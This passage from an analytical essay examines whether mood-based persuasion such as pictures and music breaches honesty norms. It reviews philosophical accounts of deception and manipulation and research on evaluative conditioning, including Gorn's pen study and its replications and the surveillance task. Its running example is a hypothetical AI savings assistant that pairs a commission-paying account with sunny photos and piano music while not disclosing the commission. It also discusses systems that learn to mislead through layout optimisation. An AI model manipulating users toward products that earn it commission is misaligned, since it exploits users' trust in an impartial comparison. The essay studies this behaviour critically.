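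Cohen also argues that deception is normally worse than manipulation. He treats the duty not to communicate falsehoods as a negative duty, a duty to refrain from something. A duty to make sure that other people reason well would be positive, and weaker if it exists at all. He adds that everyday life is full of harmless manipulation, such as smiling to ease a conversation or waiting for a good moment to ask a favour. These arguments give some support to keeping music out of honesty norms. But the division between the two duties isn't convincing for the cases that matter most here. A seller who plays a tune to cloud a buyer's judgement is doing something, so a duty not to do it looks just as negative as the duty not to lie.

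### Objections to Cohen's distinction

Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, agrees with Cohen that people can cause false beliefs without deceiving, and thinks this is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. If Cohen were right about the ethics, much of what happens online would be morally better than old-fashioned deception, and Fallis finds that hard to accept. He also argues that Cohen's definition excludes clear cases of deception. A fugitive who walks backwards through snow to mislead his pursuers may be one, since what footprints mean doesn't depend on convention.

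Fallis instead defines deception in terms of evidence. That definition covers the footprints and the edited insurance sign, but probably not the piano. Fallis also denies that deception is worse than other forms of manipulation, so on this view, classifying the music as manipulation rather than deception wouldn't make it any less serious.

Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, reject Cohen's accounts of deception and manipulation. They argue that someone can deceive an uncertain person without adding a false premise to that person's reasoning, and that manipulators sometimes use their target's good reasoning instead of disrupting it. In a poker bluff, for example, the opponent knows that a large bet usually, but not always, means a strong hand, and sensibly folds. The bluffer wins by relying on that true belief and on the opponent's good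 judgement.

They conclude that deception under uncertainty is covert manipulation. If secrecy turns manipulation into deception, the savings page might count as deceptive, because the user doesn't know why account A has the sunny photograph. Cohen (2023) replies in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that hiding a motive isn't always deceptive. In his example, Nicole asks her neighbour Isaac, who has had a stroke, to build her a shelf. She does need a shelf, but her real aim is to restore his sense of worth. Isaac is wrong about why she asked, yet it seems harsh to say she deceived him.

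Cohen accepts that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Neighbours don't usually have to explain their motives to each other, but someone who asks for an impartial comparison of savings accounts has a much better claim to know about a commission. Not mentioning it could therefore be deceptive, regardless of any music used.

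Other philosophers don't think deception requires intention. They call behaviour deceptive if its function is to mislead, meaning roughly that it has lasted because misleading others brings some benefit. For example, some predatory fireflies copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males that fly down. On this view, the flash is deceptive even if the fireflies don't intend anything.

This view doesn't require finding an intention in an AI system, so it fits one that tries thousands of layouts and keeps those that earn the most commission. If the sunny layout does best because users infer that A is safer, its function is to mislead, even though nobody planned it. But the view still requires a false or less accurate belief, so the layout isn't deceptive if it does best simply because users feel warmer towards A.

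These disputes partly reflect uncertainty about what manipulation is. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of it. A rule that relied on a sharp line between deceiving and manipulating would therefore be hard to apply to persuasion through music or mood.

### Honesty as not distorting the facts

An honesty norm can start from distortion rather than deception. The philosopher Christian Miller, in *Honesty* (2021), treats honesty as a virtue that centrally involves not intentionally distorting the facts as one sees them. On this account, it is dishonest to mislead someone with a true sentence or an edited photograph, but not to repeat an honest mistake, because the person repeating it is reporting the facts as they see them.

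Miller's account handles some cases more simply than Cohen's. If a surgeon quotes the survival rate to make an operation seem safer than she thinks it is, she intends to distort the facts as she sees them. We don't need to settle whether her words imply a false claim. The drug company also looks dishonest if it chose blue to make people think its pills were stronger, since it knew they weren't.

It is less clear what this view implies about the savings page, where every stated term is accurate. The best argument that the assistant still distorts something is that liking a savings account is a way of seeing it as good. If the assistant judges the two accounts equally good but makes A seem more attractive, it has distorted how they compare.

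This argument would make a change in liking a kind of misrepresentation, which is what someone who wants to extend honesty norms to such persuasion needs. But by the same reasoning, a candidate who wears a good suit to an interview distorts his merits, and a café that plays pleasant music distorts the merits of its coffee. One could reply that the café never promised a neutral assessment, whereas the assistant was asked for a comparison. That is a fair distinction, but it depends on the assistant's role as an adviser, not on the content of the music.

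Another, simpler objection is that a person can enjoy an advertisement for account A, feel warmly towards the account, and still judge correctly that B is just as good. It's hard to say which fact this person has got wrong.

### How much of the savings page this covers

Looking for hidden claims would catch several changes a dishonest designer might make to the savings page, such as editing the insurance sign, describing fees unevenly, failing to mention a withdrawal penalty or adding a false payment chime. The original page does none of these things. Its only likely hidden claim is its silence about the commission, if users are entitled to expect an impartial comparison.

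The approach covers the photographs only if users take them to show something false about the accounts, such as that A is the safer choice for families. If the mood of the pictures or music leads a user to that belief without seeming to show anything, Cohen would call it manipulation, while the ordinary definition of deception would cover it if someone intended the false belief. The approach doesn't cover a user who believes nothing false but opens account A because the sunshine and the piano made it more appealing.

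## How much does pairing change what people like and believe?

How much that user matters for a rule depends partly on how often sunshine and a piano change someone's mind. Most of the evidence comes from research on evaluative conditioning, the change in liking that pairing can produce.

### How a pairing experiment works

In a simple example from Schmidt and De Houwer (2012), people repeatedly see one neutral picture with a smiling face and another with an angry face. Afterwards they rate the first picture more positively than the second.

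In such an experiment, researchers choose items that people feel neutral about, such as invented brands, and pictures or sounds whose valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) is already known. Many use a standard collection of nearly 1,200 rated images, the most pleasant of which shows three puppies. Researchers then present each neutral item with pleasant or unpleasant stimuli, usually several times, and ask participants to rate the items. Repeated exposure alone can change how people feel about an item, so a careful experiment compares items that appeared equally often and differed only in what they were paired with.

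More than one mental process may cause the change in liking, which could explain why experiments disagree about the conditions it needs.

Psychologists often report the size of the change as d. This is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. Suppose people who see account A in sunshine rate it 4.5 out of 7 on average, people who see it in the rain rate it 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1. Then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

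Even a moderate effect leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a random person from the sunshine group would rate the account higher than a random person from the rain group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.52. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.47 to 0.58, so there is little doubt that pairing can change liking. But the results varied a lot, and Hofmann and colleagues estimated that about 70% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance.

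The effects were stronger when people could consciously see the pleasant or unpleasant stimulus than when it appeared too briefly for that. They were also stronger when people knew which items had appeared with which stimuli, which matters for whether people can resist the influence. They were weaker after "extinction", in which the item appears repeatedly without the stimulus. For example, a customer who sees account A's name every month on a plain bank statement might lose some of the warmth that the sunlit family created.

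A later meta-analysis, *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), found a much smaller effect. It covered attempts to use pairing for a practical purpose, such as reducing an undesirable behaviour. Across 505 effect sizes from 23,845 people, the average was 0.21 on a scale very similar to d. At that size, a comparison between one random person from each group would come out the expected way about 56% of the time. The effect was smaller when researchers measured it after a delay.

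Even 0.21 may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find nothing. The reviewers saw some signs of this bias, but the studies varied too much for them to be sure. They concluded that pairing is "minimally efficient" at changing attitudes and behaviour.

The two meta-analyses addressed different questions, so the second doesn't simply correct the first. Changing how people feel about something they already know is probably harder than giving them a first impression of an invented brand. Leeuwis, van Bommel and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the potential of evaluative conditioning in shaping attitudes*, found something similar when they paired supermarket products with pictures of healthy nature or of damage from climate change. The pictures had more effect on how sustainable a product seemed when people had been unsure about its packaging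 than when the packaging was clearly sustainable or clearly wasteful.

Someone comparing two unfamiliar savings accounts is probably more like the unsure shopper. However, a picture of a sunlit family has no bearing on an interest rate, unlike the polluted beach, which has some bearing on plastic packaging. The user can also read the accounts' actual terms on the page, which are a better basis for choosing.

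The meta-analyses also differ on which kind of measure shows a larger effect. Hofmann and colleagues found larger effects when people reported what they liked than on implicit measures, which infer liking from indirect evidence such as reaction times. The 2025 analysis found the reverse. Until someone explains the difference, neither should be treated as the true measure of liking.

It is also unclear how much pairing affects people outside the laboratory. In their review of the field, *Evaluative Conditioning*, Moran, Nudler and Bar-Anan (2023) name its relevance to everyday life as one of the most important open questions. A real commercial combines pictures, music, a voice and claims about the product, so the effect of the pictures alone is very hard to measure. Researchers can separate these elements in an experiment, but participants may watch the screen far more closely than anyone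 watches an advertisement.

### The flu drug and the baby cheetahs

One experiment from August 2012 came closer to real advertising by combining pictures with spoken information about a product. The researchers recruited 373 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers said they were testing material for a public service announcement about flu and a new treatment.

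Everyone heard the same fifteen statements. Some were about flu and others were about Fluvent, a drug the researchers had made up. The voice said that initial research suggested Fluvent was more effective than existing flu drugs, and its side effects included nausea, headache, diarrhoea and a rash. A picture of the Fluvent box stayed at the bottom of the screen, while a larger picture above it changed with each statement.

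The groups differed only in the larger pictures they saw. One group saw fifteen pleasant images, including baby cheetahs and a chocolate bar. Another saw neutral images, such as rubber bands and a rolling pin. The third saw unpleasant images, including a mutilated seal and the aftermath of a plane crash.

Participants then rated their feelings about the drug and how safe, effective and beneficial they believed it was. They also rated how likely they would be to ask a doctor for it if they had flu symptoms.

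| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Unpleasant images | Neutral images | Pleasant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the drug | 4.33 | 4.65 | 4.83 |
| Beliefs about the drug | 4.97 | 5.19 | 5.45 |
| Likelihood of asking for it | 4.08 | 4.43 | 4.71 |

The group that saw pleasant images gave significantly higher ratings on all three measures than the group that saw unpleasant ones. The researchers estimated the effect on feelings and beliefs at about d = 0.40. The result for beliefs is the most surprising, since a chocolate bar has no bearing on whether a flu drug is safe. Excluding the roughly 9% of participants who guessed what the experiment was testing made the results slightly stronger.

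However, pleasant images did not do significantly better than neutral ones on any of the three measures. This comparison is closer to ordinary advertising, because a drug company would choose between pleasant and neutral pictures for its product and would not use an unpleasant one, such as a plane crash.

Pleasant images may still work better than neutral ones. Dividing the differences between them by the spread of the ratings gives a d of about 0.28 for beliefs and a little under 0.2 for the other two measures. An experiment with about 124 people per group could easily miss effects that small, since detecting even a d of 0.28 reliably takes about 200 per group.

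The researchers also counted as likely requesters everyone who scored above the middle of the scale for asking a doctor. Pleasant images produced 18.1% more likely requesters than unpleasant images, and 8.8% more than neutral ones. An 8.8% increase would matter a great deal to a drug company, but the figure comes from the same ratings, and the difference between the pleasant and neutral groups' average ratings could be due to chance.

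The savings page shows account B next to a wet grey street. An ordinary advertiser chooses only the picture beside its own product, but an assistant that compares two products also chooses the picture beside the rival. It can therefore create the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant pictures that did have an effect in the experiment. The effect would probably be smaller, though, because a grey street is much less unpleasant than a mutilated seal.

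The participants may not have believed that Fluvent was safer. Someone who feels warmly towards a drug may rate it highly for safety without having formed any view about its safety. But the researchers found that feelings and beliefs each helped to explain people's intention to ask for the drug, which suggests that the belief ratings measured more than warmth. This evidence is modest, and the researchers said that their experiment needed replication.

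If the beliefs were real, they would show that pictures can make people think a product is safer without depicting anything about its safety. A rule against false claims would not cover this, because a picture of baby cheetahs contains no false claim.

### Music and the choice of a pen

Gorn (1982) reported the best-known experiment on advertising music in *The Effects of Music in Advertising on Choice Behavior*. He showed people slides of a coloured pen while playing either popular music from *Grease* or Indian classical music, which most of them disliked. They then chose a pen to keep, in either the advertised colour or another. People who had heard the music they liked were almost three times as likely to choose the advertised colour. Textbooks soon cited this as proof that advertisers can condition consumers' preferences.

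Kellaris and Cox, in *The Effects of Background Music in Advertising* (1989), suspected a demand effect, in which participants guess what the experimenter hopes to see and act accordingly. Gorn had told his participants that an agency was choosing music for a pen commercial, and then asked them to walk to one side of the room for one pen colour and to the other side for the other. They could have guessed his hypothesis from this.

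In their first experiment, Kellaris and Cox showed 299 students a yellow pen while playing either Mozart or a piece by Milhaud. The students liked the Mozart more, rating it 6.0 out of 7 against 1.4 for the Milhaud. Each student then took a yellow or white pen from a mixed box and filled in a questionnaire with it. The yellow pens wrote in blue and the white ones in black, so the researchers could tell from the ink which pen each student had chosen, without watching. Students who heard the Mozart were no more likely to choose a yellow pen than those who heard the Milhaud.

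In the second experiment, Kellaris and Cox read Gorn's procedure aloud to 136 students and asked them to imagine hearing pleasant or unpleasant music, but played none. The students then chose pens from opposite sides of the room. This time there was a large effect.

In the third experiment, 171 students heard either the Beatles' "Twist and Shout" or Indian music by Ravi Shankar. Half of the experiment copied Gorn's procedure exactly, and the other half used the mixed box and a vaguer explanation. Neither half showed a significant effect.

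| Experiment | Chose the advertised pen after liked music | Chose it after disliked music |
|---|---|---|
| Mozart or Milhaud, mixed box | 56% | 59% |
| Imagined music, Gorn's procedure | 64% | 36% |
| Beatles or Shankar, Gorn's procedure | 54% | 49% |
| Beatles or Shankar, mixed box | 58% | 60% |

The result with imagined music doesn't prove that Gorn's participants were doing what they thought he wanted, but it shows that his procedure could produce such a result without any conditioning. The two halves of the third experiment were too small to rule out a modest effect, but together the experiments with real music make it hard to believe that one minute of a pleasant tune triples a pen's chances of being chosen. Kellaris and Cox limited their conclusion to a single pairing, since other researchers had found conditioning in more favourable circumstances.

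Other attempts to repeat Gorn's result have mostly been discouraging too. In *Music in Advertisements for Unmentionable Products*, Pitt and Abratt (1988) tried Gorn's method with products people find embarrassing, and the music did not influence participants' choices. Vermeulen and colleagues (2014) reported three studies whose combined results showed no effect.

Vermeulen and Beukeboom (2015), in *Effects of Music in Advertising*, had more success when they tested people individually, so that participants could not influence one another. They found a weak effect in their first experiment, for products that people choose without much thought, but none in their second, for products that people care more about. According to *What kinds of online video advertising music do people like?*, their results suggest that one short pairing with music may affect choice, but by less than Gorn reported.

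A savings account is more like the products people care about than like a free pen, so the piano music played with account A looks fairly harmless, at least if the user hears it only once.

A familiar song may help a brand more than a pleasant but unfamiliar sound. In another experiment, pairing brands with music people recognised increased brand choice by 6% (d = 0.21), and the effect was larger when they also liked the music.

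Repetition doesn't guarantee an effect either. Bosshard and Walla (2023), in *Sonic Influence on Initially Neutral Brands*, asked people to rate 300 real brands and picked 60 that each person felt neutral about. They then paired half of these with pleasant sounds and half with unpleasant ones. Twenty students completed 16 rounds over three sessions, each round lasting about six minutes.

The students' ratings of the brands did not change. An implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort brands together with pleasant or unpleasant words, also showed no clear effect of the pairing. Only the electrical activity in the students' brains changed. Bosshard and Walla took this to mean that the sounds had altered attitudes below the level of consciousness.

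That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The students' brains responded differently to the brand names after the pairings, but this doesn't show that the pairings changed how much the students liked the brands or which they would have chosen in a shop. For the brands paired with pleasant sounds, the main test of change across sessions was not significant, and the researchers found a difference only after looking at the graphs and testing shorter stretches of time. With twenty participants, though, the study could have missed a small change in liking. It gives little reason for concern about the music on the savings page, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

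### Statements that nobody asserts

Words can also influence people without anyone asserting them. A true/false quiz, for example, contains statements that its author doesn't vouch for. People still tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

This may only mean that the statement feels familiar when people see it again, not that they have come to believe it. Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, looked for a way to distinguish belief from familiarity. People who really believe a statement should also accept what follows from it and doubt what conflicts with it.

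They therefore showed people false statements such as "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". Later they asked whether the space shuttle Columbia had disintegrated over Texas in 2003. It had, but anyone who believed the first statement would have reason to doubt it. Familiarity can't easily explain such doubt, because familiarity should make related statements seem more true.

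Mikell and Powell ran three experiments, with final samples of 378, 286 and 475 people. In the first, most participants met the false statements in a true/false quiz. In the second, they rated how interesting the statements were, knowing that some were false. In the third, they chose which of two statements the average person would find more believable, with a reminder each time that either could be false. In all three, people became more likely to accept what followed from the false statements and less likely to accept what contradicted them.

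The effects were small. In a simplified analysis that counted only whether people answered "true" or "false", a 50% chance of calling an implied statement true would have risen to about 57% in the first two experiments and 53% in the third. In that analysis, the third result was compatible with no effect, although the main analysis found one. The researchers tested people within the same session, so the experiments don't show how long these beliefs last.

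These experiments used only statements, so they don't show that pictures or music can create beliefs. But they matter for norms that apply only to what a system asserts. Suppose the savings assistant offered the user a short quiz that included "True or false: account B's bank was fined for losing customers' money." The assistant wouldn't have asserted this, and could even give the right answer at the end, but some users might still trust account B a little less. A norm could address the quiz by covering false statements that a system displays for no good reason. Such a norm would be easier to write than one about pictures, because an inspector can check whether the bank was fined.

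Mikell and Powell's method would also be a good way to test the flu-drug result. If the baby cheetahs really made people believe that Fluvent was safer, those people should also have inferred, for example, that a doctor would be less likely to warn against taking it with other medicines. The flu-drug researchers measured only people's beliefs about the drug and their intention to ask for it.

### Lasting effects and real choices

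The effects of pairing seem to fade, but they don't always disappear immediately. Leeuwis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people drank less beer in the week after researchers used pairing to try to make them dislike it. In another, pictures or texts about nature in a virtual supermarket affected people's reported purchases for up to two weeks. But Leeuwis and colleagues call the evidence on lasting effects in health research inconclusive, and the 2025 meta-analysis found smaller effects after a delay.

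A short-lived effect can influence a single decision. The warmth a user feels towards account A only needs to last until they open it. They may then keep the account for years, long after they have forgotten the photograph. A change in liking that disappears within an hour would matter much less for a choice people make every day, such as what to have for lunch.

Pairing can affect what people choose as well as how they rate it, and the clearest evidence comes from food. *All I Need Is Two*, a review of pairing as an addition to therapy, describes an experiment that paired snacks with pictures of obese bodies. Students liked those snacks less afterwards, and the pairing also affected what they picked in a choice test. Other food studies have found similar effects on choice. The snack experiment used unpleasant images with an obvious connection to eating, so it is weaker evidence about pleasant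 images unrelated to the product.

Evidence from ordinary shops is more limited. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) observed 435 visitors to a wine shop that played music stereotypically associated with particular products. An earlier, much smaller study had found that such music affected what people bought, but this one found no significant effect. The experiment tested whether music could bring a product to mind, not whether it could make the product more likeable, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about small studies of music.

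The best evidence that a picture can influence a serious financial choice is still the South African loan experiment, in which replacing a man's photograph with a woman's raised applications by just over half a percentage point. The photographs appeared only once, so this wasn't a standard conditioning experiment. The result also might not hold for other pictures or products.

An effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect in any one person, but it could be worth a lot of money. If a million people used the savings assistant and its photographs had the same effect, more than 5,000 extra people would open account A.

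## Do people notice the influence, and can they resist it?

Photographs that win account A one extra customer in every two hundred users would matter less if those customers could have protected themselves. To do that, a user has to notice that A is shown with a photograph of a sunlit family, realise that the photograph makes A more appealing, and then discount that appeal. A user can manage one of these steps and fail at the next. For example, one user may remember the photograph perfectly but think it made no difference, while another may realise that it makes A more appealing but be unable to discount the effect.

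Most of the research concerns pairing awareness, which means knowing which item appeared with which pleasant or unpleasant stimulus. (Psychologists call it contingency awareness.)

### Noticing the pairing

The best-known evidence that pairing can influence people without their noticing comes from the surveillance task, which the psychologists Olson and Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants play a security guard, watching a stream of pictures and words and pressing a key whenever a target appears. Among the items they can ignore, one cartoon creature always appears beside something pleasant and another always beside something unpleasant. Afterwards, people tend to prefer the creature paired with pleasant things, even if they don't mention the pairings when asked.

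Moran, Hughes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,478 adults in twelve laboratories, using a design that Olson and Fazio approved (*Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, 2021). The creatures were unfamiliar Pokémon. Each appeared twenty times, for a second and a half each time, with pictures or with words such as "terrific" or "useless". Participants then filled in two unrelated questionnaires, chose between pairs of images and answered questions about what they had noticed.

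The result depended on who counted as unaware. Olson and Fazio's original criterion used two open questions, including whether participants had noticed anything "out of the ordinary". People counted as aware only if they correctly described both pairings. More people counted as aware under each of the replication's three other criteria.

| Who counted as aware | Share excluded | Effect among everyone else |
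|---|---|---|
| Described both pairings correctly (original criterion) | 9% | 0.12 |
| Mentioned any systematic pairing | 32% | 0.05 |
| Said yes when asked directly whether the pairings had happened | 49% | 0.03 |
| Said yes and also identified the right creatures | 28% | 0.05 |

The effects are on a scale very similar to d. Only the effect of 0.12 was statistically significant, but the four results didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment couldn't show that the choice of criterion mattered. Olson and Fazio considered it a successful replication, while some of their co-authors took the same results as evidence against unaware conditioning.

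Seven of those co-authors reanalyzed the data in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022) and found that the awareness measures were unreliable. If the four criteria had differed only in strictness, anyone who counted as aware under a criterion that few people met would also have counted as aware under those that more people met. Nearly half of the participants did not fit this pattern. When the researchers excluded everyone who counted as aware under any of the criteria, 665 people remained, and the effect among them was 0.00.

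They traced the original effect to 333 people who knew something about the pairings but not enough to fail Olson and Fazio's test, such as those who had noticed only one of the two. This explanation is imperfect because the group also included people who had mixed up the creatures, and that mistaken conscious belief should have pushed their preferences in the opposite direction. But the result of 0.00 doesn't depend on this explanation.

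The evidence against very small effects is weaker. The confidence interval around 0.00 extended to 0.10, and an effect of that size could still interest a company with a million users. In one analysis, the data favoured no effect over some effect by about 23 to 1. With an assumption better suited to tiny effects, the ratio fell to 1.6 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

Another common method is biased against finding unaware effects. Researchers show people each item again, ask whether it had appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant, and treat a wrong answer as a sign of unawareness. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, point out that this assumes everyone likes the pleasant pictures. Someone who is afraid of dogs and sees a brand beside a puppy might remember the puppy, answer "unpleasant" and dislike the brand. The researchers would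 record an unaware person whose liking had moved in the wrong direction, and enough such cases could hide a real effect.

They estimate that about 4% of people would feel neutral or worse about a typical "pleasant" picture. To correct for this, they accounted for each participant's own feelings about the pictures. Their four experiments, with 502 people in total, still found no unaware effect, though they add that this doesn't prove there is none.

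All these methods rely on asking people about the pairings afterwards, when they may have forgotten something they noticed. Other researchers have tried to stop people from noticing the pairings at all, by flashing the pictures too briefly to be seen, showing them at the edge of vision, or suppressing them with distracting patterns shown to the other eye. Others keep participants too busy with another task to take in the pairings. *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) reports that both kinds of experiment have generally found no support for unconscious conditioning.

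Studies disagree on whether people must remember a pairing for it to affect their liking. One group used a statistical model to separate liking from memory and found a small effect that didn't depend on remembering the pairing. Another group found an effect among people who said they were guessing, but Stahl and colleagues didn't find it in three experiments of their own. They gave participants one set of buttons to report a pairing they felt they remembered and another to report their feelings when they didn't remember one. People who used the second set showed no clear effect.

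Hidden or subliminal pairing therefore looks like a weak way to influence people. But the photographs on the savings page are in plain view, and noticing a pairing doesn't seem to protect people from it. In the surveillance task, people who counted as aware showed effects of between 0.24 and 0.37, depending on the criterion for awareness, which is larger than any effect among the unaware.

### Noticing the effect

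The surveillance experiments asked people which items had appeared together, not whether the pairings had changed their preferences. There is much less evidence on whether people can notice such a change. In the flu-drug experiment, few participants guessed what the researchers were testing, although the pictures were in plain view. But they could have missed the purpose of the experiment and still noticed a change in their own feelings.

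People may not be able to tell what influenced them, partly because they sometimes infer the cause of a feeling from the feeling itself. Someone who likes a brand but can't remember the pictures shown with it may conclude that the pictures must have been pleasant. Stahl and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people's feelings distorted their memory of the pairings even when they claimed to remember them clearly, and their own results suggest the same. A user who says that the photographs didn't affect their choice of account A may be right, but their saying so isn't strong evidence.

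Some psychologists think pairing works because people mistake the source of a feeling. On this view, a user feels warmly towards the family in the photograph and takes the warmth for a reaction to the account, so the effect should be strongest when people don't notice the pairing. That is hard to reconcile with the results of the surveillance task, where participants who were aware of the pairing showed larger effects.

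### Trying to reverse the influence

Most adults know that banks choose cheerful photographs on purpose, so it matters whether knowing this helps them resist the influence. This is difficult to test, because a reaction people control can hide one they don't. If a user ends up feeling neutral about account A, the photograph may have had no effect, or the user may have corrected for it just enough to cancel it.

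In *Dissociating controllable and uncontrollable effects of affective stimuli on attitudes and consumption*, Hütter and Sweldens (2018) got around this by asking some people to reverse the influence. They told one group to like whatever appeared with pleasant pictures and dislike whatever appeared with unpleasant ones, and told the other group to do the opposite. If people had complete control, the second group's preferences would be a mirror image of the first group's. The second group reversed the influence only partly.

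The researchers modeled each answer as arising in one of three ways. With probability *c*, the person controls the answer and follows the instruction. If control fails, the picture determines the answer with probability *u*, regardless of the instruction. If neither happens, the person answers "positive" with probability *r*, which reflects a general tendency to give that answer.

In *Evidence Suggestive of Uncontrollable Attitude Acquisition replicates in an Instructions-based Evaluative Conditioning*, Corneille, Mierop and colleagues told 188 people that twelve unfamiliar products would appear with pleasant pictures and twelve others with unpleasant ones. Participants had to apply or reverse the influence of the pictures and then judge each product positive or negative. The researchers estimated *c* at 0.36, *u* at 0.30 and *r* at 0.62. The equations below take the form that Heycke and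 Gawronski give for a closely related model in *Co-Occurrence and Relational Information in Evaluative Learning*.

| Pictures | Instruction | Probability of answering "positive" | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Apply | *c* + (1 − *c*)*u* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)*r* | 83% | 83% |
| Unpleasant | Apply | (1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)*r* | 28% | 27% |
| Pleasant | Reverse | (1 − *c*)*u* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)*r* | 47% | 48% |
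| Unpleasant | Reverse | *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *u*)*r* | 64% | 64% |

In the third row, someone should dislike a product because its pictures are pleasant. Control fails 64% of the time, and the picture determines the answer in 30% of those cases, which gives 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.19. In the other 70%, the person answers "positive" with probability 0.62, which gives 0.64 × 0.70 × 0.62 = 0.28. Together, these give a 47% chance of a "positive" answer.

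The observed answers can also be used to calculate *c* and *u*. People who applied the influence answered "positive" 56 percentage points more often for pleasant pictures than for unpleasant ones (83 minus 27). With complete control, the other group would have shown a gap of 56 points in the opposite direction, but its gap in that direction was only 16 (64 minus 48). Control pushes the two groups apart, so it accounts for half the distance between them, or (56 + 16) ÷ 2 = 36 points, which gives a *c* of 0.36. The picture pushes both groups the same way and accounts for (56 − 16) ÷ 2 = 20 points. Dividing 0.20 by the 0.64 of cases in which control failed gives a *u* of about 0.31, close to the published estimate.

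In this experiment, *u* means that the pictures determined about a fifth of all answers, regardless of what people were trying to do. It doesn't mean that 30% of people are unable to resist them.

In six experiments, Hütter and Sweldens found that *c* depended on how motivated people were and how much attention they could spare, while *u* seemed to depend on neither. Both helped predict which products people chose and how much they consumed. If *u* really measures an influence people can't control, telling users to concentrate won't remove it.

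But the experiment with the 188 people gives a reason to doubt that reading, because *u* was still 0.30 even though they never saw any pictures. They read that the pictures would come later and judged the products straight away, so *u* couldn't have been measuring an unconscious effect of seeing the pictures. Corneille and colleagues, who include Hütter, suggest that people may have to form the ordinary impression ("this one gets the nice pictures") before they can reverse it, and that this impression sometimes comes to mind when they answer. They also warn that "uncontrollable" is a label for a number in a model, and that something other than learning might contribute to that number.

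Asking people to reverse an influence is also odd. A user comparing savings accounts only needs to give the sunshine no weight, which may well be easier than disliking A because of it.

### Sunscreen, skin cancer and warnings

Pairing two things may influence people even when they know that the real relation is the opposite of what the pairing suggests. Heycke and Gawronski imagine a campaign that promotes sunscreen by printing pictures of skin cancer on the bottle. Buyers would understand that sunscreen prevents skin cancer, but they might still find the bottle a little off-putting.

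The experiments behind this idea paired invented drugs with pictures of healthy or unhealthy conditions, such as thick hair or tooth decay. The word "causes" or "prevents" appeared between each drug and its picture. If people went only by the meaning, a picture of tooth decay should improve their opinion of a drug that prevents it as much as it worsens their opinion of a drug that causes it.

Gawronski and Brannon, in *Attitudinal Effects of Stimulus Co-occurrence and Stimulus Relations*, combined three such experiments with 1,154 people. When the word was "causes", people preferred drugs that appeared with healthy pictures (d = 0.48). When it was "prevents", they preferred drugs that appeared with unhealthy pictures (d = 0.18). People's preferences followed the word's meaning in both cases, but the effect was smaller when the pairing alone would have favored the opposite preference.

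The researchers also warned half of the participants that repeated pairings can change how people respond to a product, whatever the product does. They told this group to avoid the effect by concentrating on the words, and promised $100 to whoever did best. The warned participants reported trying harder to resist, averaging 5.2 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for the others.

The warning made people rely more on the stated relation but did not measurably weaken the effect of the pairing. Similarly, a warning on the savings page might make users pay more attention to fees and interest without making the sunlit family less appealing.

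A warning that raises the share of answers decided by the stated relation can reduce the effect of pairing, even if the model's number for pairing stays the same. That number applies only when the relation hasn't already decided the answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the relation decides 30% of answers and the pairing decides 10% of the rest, which is 7% of the total. If a warning raises the 30% to 50%, the pairing decides only 5% of the total.

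The participants also had just one second to answer each question. The researchers chose this limit to stop people from correcting themselves at the last moment, and both theories they were comparing predict that people would do better with more time. Someone choosing a savings account can take all evening. The experiment therefore shows that a warning doesn't stop the influence from forming, but not whether a warned user could set it aside while reading the terms.

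Researchers also dispute whether these models detect an effect of pairing at all. Bading, in *Does mere co-occurrence affect evaluation?*, argues that we can't yet tell from the models. One difficulty is that forgetting could produce the same pattern. If people forget "prevents" more easily than "causes", some will remember only that the sunscreen had something to do with cancer and judge it accordingly.

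### When a correction arrives

A correction seems to work better if people get it before they see the images. In a later paper, *How People (Fail to) Control the Influence of Affective Stimuli on Attitudes* (2025), Hütter and Sweldens asked why people fail to control some of the influence. Participants saw logos of drinking-water brands with pleasant or unpleasant images, and learned either beforehand or afterwards whether the images gave a correct impression of the brand.

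The proposed explanation is that people who know in advance can store a single corrected impression, such as "bad brand". People who find out later have already stored "pleasant" and can only add a correction to it. If they forget the correction, the pleasant impression remains, and their forgetting would look like an inability to control the influence. The researchers still conclude that people don't control some of the influence when they first see the images.

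The paper's supplement, *Transparent Reporting and Explanation of Deviations from the Preregistrations*, reports two experiments that tested people again after 24 hours. People who knew about the images beforehand generally had more control, although in one experiment this advantage was no longer clear the next day. Control weakened overnight in both experiments, while the uncontrolled part of the influence did not fall significantly. The researchers had expected control to fade faster in people who learned about the images afterwards, but it didn't, which counts against the explanation.

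For the savings page, this suggests that the line "These photographs contain no information about the accounts" would help more above the photographs than in a confirmation email. It also suggests that a user who sees through the photographs at first may be less able to later.

### Association or inference?

Psychologists disagree about why pairing changes liking. On the associative account, the mind automatically links things that appear together, whatever the relation between them. A sunscreen bottle then picks up some of the unpleasantness of the cancer picture, even though the buyer understands the message. Most supporters of this account also accept a second process, in which people reason about what they see.

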